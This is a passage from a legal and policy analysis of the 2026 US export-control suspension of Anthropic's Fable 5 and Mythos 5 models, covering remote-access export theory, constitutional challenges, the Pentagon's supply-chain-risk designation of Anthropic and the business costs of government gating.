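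Mayer Brown nevertheless offers the theory as a narrower reading of the government's action. BIS may have wanted to deal with the offensive abilities of two particular models, without claiming authority over AI models in general. That would make the letter less alarming for other companies, but they have no assurance that BIS sees it this way.

### Remote access

The letter treated use of the models as an export on two grounds. The first, territory, covers "sending or taking" a model out of the United States. The second, citizenship, covers the "release" of a model to a foreign national. The territorial ground is hard to apply to a hosted service. When someone in Berlin uses Fable 5, the model stays on the provider's servers and only the answer is sent to the user. Hoefer (2026), a technology lobbyist, writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Congress and BIS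 built these rules around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, so they fit awkwardly with a service that anyone can call at any time.

The second way depends on whether a model's answer releases the model itself. BIS's earlier statements suggest it does not. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Even a brief look at an item may not count as a release. A person using Fable 5 sees none of its weights, architecture or source code, so the Harvard Law Review essay describes calling the exchange a release as "a considerable stretch".

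BIS has taken a similar view of cloud computing, in which customers use software or computing power on someone else's machines. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that the provider ships or transmits nothing controlled to the user. Companies relied on the opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. BIS can change its position, but Mayer Brown reads the letter as simply assuming an authority over remote access that BIS had never claimed before.

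#### The argument from distillation

The government's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the original's abilities without anyone copying the weights. If answers can carry a capability abroad, access starts to look like a slow release of the technology. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss, since it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have distilled its models.

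The Harvard Law Review essay predicts this argument and answers it with a comparison from the regulations. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export.

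The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose to exclude object code, whereas nobody has yet written a rule about distillation, and BIS could decide that distillation is the more serious danger. A better objection may be that the argument justifies only a much smaller control. Distilling a model takes a huge number of questions, so a rule aimed at it would restrict bulk use by suspicious accounts and leave ordinary foreign customers alone.

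It is also unclear whether Lutnick had distillation in mind. Hoefer links distillation to a reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, since such a group might distil or reverse-engineer the model. But he notes that the report has only one source.

#### The exception for published software

Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument plausible. Anthropic said Fable 5 had gone to hundreds of millions of people.

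The exception would have been easier to use if the controlled item was access to a model rather than its weights. Anthropic could then argue that the public already had access to Fable 5. It has never published the model's weights, so a court that treated those as the controlled item could reject the defence. Mythos 5 would have been harder to defend either way, because only selected partners ever received it.

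#### How far apart are the two views?

Rozenshtein's article and the Harvard Law Review essay agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein wrote that there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework", but he was writing the day before the letter became public and had to guess which laws it cited. He was also comparing the letter with the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which he considered legally dubious. He thought it "far from clear" that remote use involved any export, so his view that the framework was plausible applies more strongly to the weights than to outputs. The published letter made the broad claim about access that he had doubted.

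If the broad claim is right, it will also apply to companies other than Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI products over the internet to foreigners could need licences, especially for security tools that find software flaws. Employing foreign staff to build or maintain AI systems could also require a licence, whether the staff work in the United States or abroad.

How many models this would cover depends on a choice that Hoefer says the government is making without announcing it. The government could restrict a model only when its marginal risk is large, or restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Nearly every frontier model has such a capability, so the second test would cover many more. It is also easier to apply, because officials wouldn't need to know what every other model in the world can do.

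Kessler gave Congress no sign that BIS had abandoned its claim. According to S&P Global, a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict a model's spread if they ignored the process in the June executive order.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter to Anthropic, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The bill was aimed at chips, because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that physical export controls currently "do not apply to remote access of items". *Congressman Lawler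 Debates Remote Access Security Act on House Floor*, published by his office, gives the vote as 369 to 22.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House has passed, would let BIS extend existing export controls to the remote use of American goods, software or technology. The government would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*).

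Critics of the June letter argue that the House would not have needed to grant BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both make this point, and WilmerHale adds that BIS itself had pressed for the bill. The argument has limits, since a 2026 vote in one chamber can't change the meaning of a 2018 statute, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. BIS's support for the bill is stronger evidence, because the agency was asking for an authority that it then used in June as if it already had it.

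Even if the bill had been law, it might not have covered the use of Fable 5. It would extend export controls to remote access, which would solve the problem of "release", but only for items that BIS already regulates. BIS would still have had to show that Fable 5 was "technology" of that kind.

Latham & Watkins reports that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate had still not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

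BIS has meanwhile acted without it, issuing a rule on remote access to chips in mid-November. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

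BIS also maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies in the region, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. BIS's position is also hard to reconcile with its support for a bill to close that gap.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule. Still, BIS has a stronger legal basis here than it had with Fable 5, because a chip physically crosses a border and BIS can attach conditions to that export. The rule also names the countries of concern, sets a numerical threshold and allows public comments until January, none of which the June letter did. But BIS also kept a faster option, since the rule lets it impose the same requirement by informing a single company, according to National Law Review's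 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Congress may soon write part of this into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that legislators agreed in early December to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, with provisions to stop Chinese firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. These provisions concern chips and would leave open whether BIS can control who uses a model.

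### Why sanctions law is a weak alternative

Sanctions law seems a better basis than export control law for restricting an online service, because it doesn't depend on anyone releasing technology. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control uses it to run most sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services.

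But an exemption in the same statute, the Berman Amendment, bars the president from using the statute to control "informational materials". The exemption reflects the value American law places on free access to information. Fable 5 produces text, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the model and its outputs are arguably informational. A court might treat an essay written by the model differently from a working attack program, but a ban on all foreign use would block both.

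The government could also have invoked Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. That order was designed for imports, such as foreign equipment in American networks. Under it, officials also determine which countries or persons are adversaries, so, like the military intelligence rule, it would be a poor fit for a ban on every foreigner. The Treasury could not have acted in the same way, because it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

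The Commerce Department also cannot easily adopt the Treasury's approach to cloud services. The Treasury treats a cloud service as a kind of "transaction", a word from the sanctions statute. The deemed export rule requires a "release", under a different statute, so a broad reading of "transaction" does not broaden the meaning of "release".

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One lawsuit gave a court the chance to answer these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, on 23 June 2026. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company can't recover the competitive position it loses during a suspension, The Next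 Web reports. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to set the letter aside and to issue a preliminary injunction stopping the government from enforcing it in the meantime. It argued that the letter went beyond what three statutes allow: the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

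The claim under the Export Control Reform Act looks the strongest. It concerned whether access to a hosted model is a release, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that the government's probable answer doesn't follow easily from the statute or the regulations. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials, which the emergency powers act exempts. That claim faced an extra obstacle because the department had cited a different statute.

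Legion would have been a useful test case because its Canadian developers had no evident connection to Chinese or Russian military intelligence and used the model only through Anthropic's service. The government therefore could not have won by arguing that the customer was suspicious or that a file had been copied.

The case ended before it could serve that purpose. Legion dropped it after Anthropic's international customers regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, an announcement from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process".

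The department never gave up its claim either. When Lutnick ended the controls in a letter of 30 June, he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for the export of the two models, "including deemed export" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He was still describing access to the models as something his department could require a licence for.

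## What do free speech and due process require?

Even if Congress has given the Commerce Department power over access to AI models, the Constitution limits how officials may use that power. The First Amendment restricts government control of speech, and the Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. No known court ruling applies either amendment to a restriction on releasing a model. The closest guidance comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s and Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon.

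### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. According to the news outlet SAN, the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, so he sued. In April 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code is speech. That December she ruled that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a government act that stops speech before it occurs. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

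By then President Clinton had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder export rules, but the judge struck down the licensing of source code under those rules too. In 1999 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed with her. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and faced no firm deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Their ruling covered only source code, which cryptographers write partly for each other to read, and did not decide the status of the object code that machines run.

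The appellate opinion in *Bernstein*, which people often cite as settling that code is speech, has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended a few years later without a final appellate ruling. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it added that the government may have good reason to regulate what the code does.

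### Is a model speech?

Model weights have the weakest claim to protection. Nobody can learn a method by reading billions of numbers the way a cryptographer could by reading Snuffle. According to SAN, courts have protected code when it resembles ordinary communication and its expressive value outweighs its function. Rozenshtein sees reason to automatically protect the research papers and human-readable code behind the weights, but not the distribution of the weights themselves.

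Customers received only Fable 5's answers, not the model itself. A model's answers are mostly words, so they have a better claim to protection as speech. A developer could argue that these words are partly its own expression, because it trains the model to follow principles it chose. A coalition of groups supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon argued that forcing Claude to express ideas Anthropic rejects would be compelled speech.

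But the developer doesn't choose individual answers, or even see most of them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

Users' rights would have been an awkward basis for challenging the June letter. The Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, and they were most of the people whose access the letter restricted. Americans have a right to receive information, but the letter did not restrict their access, so they would have had to show that the government was responsible for Anthropic's decision to cut everyone off. Foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, would have had a more direct complaint.

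The opposing view is that a model is a tool. If Fable 5 writes a working attack program, that program can break into a computer whether or not it also expresses an idea, and the government can ban burglars' tools without banning books about burglary. The argument is persuasive for attack code but much less so for an essay or a legal draft. Because one model produces all of these, the case for a restriction depends heavily on how precisely it targets the dangerous uses.

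### How strict would a court be?

The June letter would almost certainly have failed if a court had treated access to a model as fully protected speech. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War despite the government's claims about national security. The June letter also lacked the safeguards that the Court required of licensing schemes in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Such schemes must have a short, fixed deadline and prompt review by a court, and the censor must start the court case and prove that the film is unprotected.

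Courts are more lenient when a rule targets what something does and only incidentally restricts speech. The government then needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court used this kind of test to uphold a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American operations. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They gave substantial weight to the government's judgement that China could use the app to collect data on Americans.

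A government lawyer defending the June letter would rely heavily on that deference, but the TikTok case was very different. Congress passed the TikTok law after a long investigation and gave a company under a foreign adversary's influence 270 days to sell. Lutnick gave an American company only hours to comply, and there was no public evidence for a judge to defer to. His letter also covered harmless uses, so it might have failed even the lenient test unless the government could show that Anthropic's filters were too weak.

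No judge has had to choose between these approaches. Mondaq notes that Anthropic worked with the government instead of challenging the controls in court, and Legion LegalTech's lawsuit made no First Amendment argument.

### When does a request become coercion?

The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Officials are free to persuade a private company, but they can't use threats to make it suppress speech that the government couldn't lawfully ban.

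The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young readers, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but a distributor stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

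The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that the group could pursue its claim. They asked whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts commonly consider four things, and for GPT-5.6 they point in different directions:

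- **Wording and tone.** The public record contains a request and no explicit threat.
- **The official's power.** This points strongly to coercion. SAN reports that Lutnick personally pressed Sam Altman to get sign-off from other agencies before even a limited release. Lutnick had also signed the June letter to Anthropic.
- **How the company understood it.** Altman told staff that limiting the release was the fastest way to a wide one. This suggests that he thought OpenAI needed the government's agreement, though he did not say he felt threatened.
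- **Any mention of consequences.** An unnamed official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Nobody has reported that officials told OpenAI what would happen if it refused.

A developer that has just seen a rival lose its main product will understand a threat that officials leave unstated. But an implied threat alone would not win the case. A court would still have to accept that releasing a model is speech and that officials wanted to suppress it. OpenAI would also have to show that government pressure caused the restriction. Altman's public statement would support that claim, but the company's own published reasons would undercut it. OpenAI also has little reason to sue, since GPT-5.6 is now on sale and the government will review its next model.

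### Due process and the order of 12 June

Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, to decide how much procedure the Fifth Amendment requires. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing more procedure. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the test to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. Nobody has asked a court to apply it to the June export order, but the facts are clear enough to try applying it.

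Anthropic had a large interest at stake, since it lost a product with hundreds of millions of users for 18 days. The government could answer that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, as courts have repeated for more than a century, and that the letter did not forbid sales to Americans. Anthropic says officials demanded that afternoon that it take both models down, and it could cite that demand in response. In the Pentagon case, Lin found a protected interest because the government had publicly labelled Anthropic a security risk and barred it from federal work. Lutnick's letter was private, and in it he blamed possible foreign users, so that argument would be harder to make here.

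The risk of a mistake weighs in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes' warning and officials say it had several hours, but either way the letter it then received contained no evidence for it to answer. The main factual dispute was whether other public models could find the same flaws, which either side could have tested quickly. Lin describes a similar failure at the Pentagon, which assumed in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin concluded that the company could have easily corrected the mistake if officials had asked it first.

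The government's best argument is urgency. Courts have long allowed officials to act first in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), for example, the Supreme Court let health inspectors destroy rotten poultry before its owner could object. If foreign spies might already have been using the jailbreak, delaying action for discussion would have added to the danger.

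That could justify an immediate pause, but not skipping the hearing. Lin cites a rule that the D.C. Circuit had applied in August to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Before attaching such a label, officials must give notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply, unless they show a particular need for haste. The same court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) did not abolish this rule. After 12 June the government could have taken these steps within days. Instead, Anthropic got private talks in which officials held the evidence and made the decision. A judge might count those talks, or the chance to apply for a licence, as an opportunity to respond, but neither involved a neutral decision-maker.

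The 12 June order looks defensible as a pause of a few days but much harder to defend as an 18-day shutdown. A ruling would also depend on the court, because the D.C. Circuit was more willing than Judge Lin to accept urgency in Anthropic's other case.

### How much can courts review?

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company ask a judge to set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or badly explained. Congress removed most of that protection for export control decisions. Section 4821 of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts the department's functions under that act from the procedure act's provisions on public notice and comment and on judicial review. One of Legion's claims relied on the procedure act, so this exemption would have been an immediate obstacle.

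Companies can still challenge export orders in court on some grounds despite the exemption. The Supreme Court reads a law as blocking constitutional claims only if Congress says so very clearly, and section 4821 mentions only the procedure act. A company can also claim that an agency acted wholly outside its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit considered such a claim against the export regulations but rejected it because the company had not shown a clear and extreme departure from the statute. A disputed reading of "export" might not meet that standard, even if a judge thought the department was wrong.

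An AI developer has more statutory protection against losing Pentagon contracts than against an export order that stops foreign customers everywhere from using its product. Under the 2018 supply chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, an agency head must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, which officials may delay only for an urgent security need. It can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision.

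### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The supply chain dispute began before any of the release controls. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

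On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel its services. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

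Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for the company in August. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, and upheld it 2–1 in September.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
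| Measures reviewed | Trump's order to agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings; designation under one procurement statute | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Due process | Violated: no prior notice and no urgency shown | Satisfied: prompt notice and a later chance to respond |
| Retaliation for speech | Proved | Not proved |
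| Position in November | Permanent injunction | Exclusion in force; rehearing requested |

Some of these differences come from the statutes. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. The majority read the 2018 law as covering any supplier able to disrupt a product's use by manipulating it, whatever the motive. The judges noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and that the model had refused some government requests. That training might make Claude's answers look like Anthropic's own speech, but it also supported the Pentagon's case for exclusion.

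Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By contrast, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

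The two courts disagree on due process. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and explained itself. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received notice on 4 March but did not get the written determination until 19 March. According to the law firm analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the court excused the lack of earlier process because of urgency, citing the war with Iran that began within days. Lin saw no urgency, because the Pentagon controlled when it deployed any new version of Claude.

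On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

### What do we know about motive?

Both courts had the same hostile statements before them. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". A Pentagon memo said that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judges drew different inferences from this record about what caused the government to act.

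Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, relied on the timeline, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after he refused the contract term.

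Lin pointed out that the same restrictions had been in place for two years without causing any distrust. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. After the designation, a senior official told the company that a deal was "very close".

The burden of proof may explain part of the disagreement. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin required it to show only that speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The measures they reviewed also differed. A refused contract term is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, even for work unrelated to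 the military. The government conceded that he had no statutory authority for that ban.

No court has made a finding about the motive for the June export order. The earlier dispute makes retaliation a reasonable suspicion, but there is little public evidence for it. Officials had approved 111 organisations for Mythos Preview only weeks before, and Amazon's report gave them a separate reason to act. They also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the government. Officials sent OpenAI a request rather than an order, but that may be because only OpenAI agreed.

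Favouritism is also a risk, even when no one wants to punish a critic. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, raised it after the White House objected to the Mythos expansion in April. According to Mowshowitz, Chilson argued that the objection did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent, because arbitrary, informal decisions favour insiders and can be worse than formal regulation. Mowshowitz adds that such decisions make planning impossible and invite corruption.

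The 2026 record supports the first part of Chilson's argument, that some companies have much better access to officials than others. Amazon's chief executive reached the Treasury secretary on the day he raised the jailbreak, and only invited companies saw the unpublished review framework in August. There is no public evidence that anyone got a favourable decision in return, and Amazon, as an Anthropic investor, stood to lose from the shutdown. But favouritism would be hard to detect, because an organisation left off Lutnick's list of approved Mythos 5 users had no published criteria to compare itself with.

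## What does government gating cost in innovation and competition?

Government gating in 2026 blocked public access to one new model for 18 days and to another for 13. Sales kept growing at Anthropic, the company most affected. Other harms are harder to measure. Businesses can't plan around a model that may become unavailable without notice, approved companies get a head start on their competitors, and foreign suppliers start to look more dependable. Control over the best models also stays with a few companies and officials. Some of these harms come from developers gating their own models, not from the government.

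### How much time did users lose?

A delay matters more when the best model is soon surpassed. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 models to lead, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks.

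The table shows each delay divided by those seven weeks (49 days). The last column shows how much the top score would rise during each delay, based on a separate Epoch AI estimate that it has been rising by about 14 points a year.

| Restriction | Imposed by | Days | Share of a typical lead | Rise in the top score meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview | Government request | 13 | 27% | 0.5 points |
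| Fable 5 suspension | Government order | 18 | 37% | 0.7 points |
| Full federal review | Voluntary framework | 30 | 61% | 1.2 points |
| Full review, then a 13-day preview | Both of the above kinds | 43 | 88% | 1.6 points |
| From Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | Anthropic | 63 | 129% | 2.4 points |

The percentages make the Fable 5 suspension look worse than it was, because Fable 5 never led this index. It scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April, scored 161.3, a difference far too small to show which model was better. During the 18-day suspension, Anthropic's customers could also fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158.3. At 14 points a year, Opus 4.8 was about ten weeks of progress behind Fable 5, but it was still one of the strongest models in the world.

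Epoch also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the increase is within the margin of error. If it counted only clear improvements, several leads would be longer, and each delay would be a smaller share of them. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the jumps from one leader to the next are now smaller than in GPT-4's time, so a user who misses one leading model loses less capability.

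A developer can train its next model while the government examines the current one, so these delays also don't necessarily add up. If every model came out 30 days late, the public would stay a month behind rather than fall further behind with each release. The delays would accumulate if developers needed income or user feedback from one model before they could build the next. They might also accumulate if reviews kept taking up technical staff, as the June talks in Washington did for both companies.

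In other respects the percentages understate the cost, because the index averages many kinds of task and can't show what a security team lost when Mythos 5 went offline. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, says that companies use the restricted models to find flaws in their own code, so taking them offline hurts defenders as well as attackers.

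A day of suspension after launch also does more harm than a day of waiting before it, because customers have already started to build on the product. On 12 June, nobody knew the suspension would last 18 days. Six days into it, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the most likely return date was around 22 July, with a range from late June to the end of January 2027.

### Planning around a model that may vanish

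Lawyers who advise businesses saw the suspension mainly as a risk to business continuity. The law firm Steptoe wrote that any team that had standardised on one model now knew it could lose that model without warning for an indefinite period, and concluded that nobody should let critical work depend on a single model. Steptoe also suggested that the order's focus on nationality, taken to its extreme, might force an international firm to decide which tools its staff could use based on their citizenship instead of their jobs.

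The suspension immediately created tedious work for affected companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that might call either model. Some would call Fable 5 even though no one had chosen it, because they switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model. A client could redirect these tools to Opus 4.8, but first it had to check whether its contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed the change. Legion LegalTech's complaint about the suspension was a common one, but unlike most affected companies, it sued.

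These precautions cost money even if the government never issues another order. A company that keeps a second supplier ready has to test its product on two models and may avoid features that only one of them offers. But prudent companies should be doing some of this anyway, since a model can also fail, become too expensive or be retired by its developer.

In a letter to the administration on 3 August, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) argued that if nobody can predict when the government will restrict a model, everyone will plan around the risk. Developers may delay releases or move money away from frontier work, customers may keep American models out of important systems, and allies may doubt that the models will be available when they need them. According to Steptoe, one of the five, Mark Kelly of Arizona, had said in June that he agreed with the administration about the danger of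 Anthropic's models. In August he objected to how the government had acted, which he and his colleagues called "ad hoc and unpredictable".

The senators were describing incentives and gave little evidence that developers or customers had already changed their behaviour. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, also told Roytburg that the government's reactive style would have a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. OpenAI went on to release GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra, but smaller decisions, such as a bank's choice not to use Fable 5, would not be publicly visible.

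### Did the suspension hurt Anthropic?

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so investors had to price the risk that officials might shut off its main product. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts made before and after the order. The central estimates hardly changed, with annualised revenue for May 2027 still forecast at $93 billion and the share sale still expected in December 2026.

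After the government imposed the controls, FutureSearch cut the chance it gave of the sale happening before late May 2027 from 88% to 78%. It also cut the low end of its range for the company's market value 90 days after the sale from $750 billion to $627 billion. When the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, FutureSearch raised that figure to about $720 billion, which reversed roughly three-quarters of the drop. It did not expect a full recovery, because investors had learned that the government could impose such controls.

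These are one forecaster's estimates, not market prices, but later events are consistent with limited damage. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast. However, its prospectus warned that the company's public positions on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

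Revenue figures support the same conclusion, though less strongly. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $47 billion in May. By the end of July it was above $65 billion, about 38% higher, even though the suspension fell between the two dates.

That increase can't show that the suspension did no harm:

- A run rate isn't audited revenue, and it depends on which weeks a company scales up. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* also notes that Anthropic may count some sales through cloud partners in full where its peers count only their own share.
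- Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it went offline. Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product, ran on models that the order didn't touch.
- The period includes several weeks before the suspension and a month after it, so a fall in June could disappear from the total.
- Sales might have grown even faster without the order.

The prospectus gives firmer figures. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion for April to June and $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves about $4.7 billion for January to March. So revenue more than doubled in the quarter that included the suspension, then grew by only 45% in the next quarter, to $16.8 billion.

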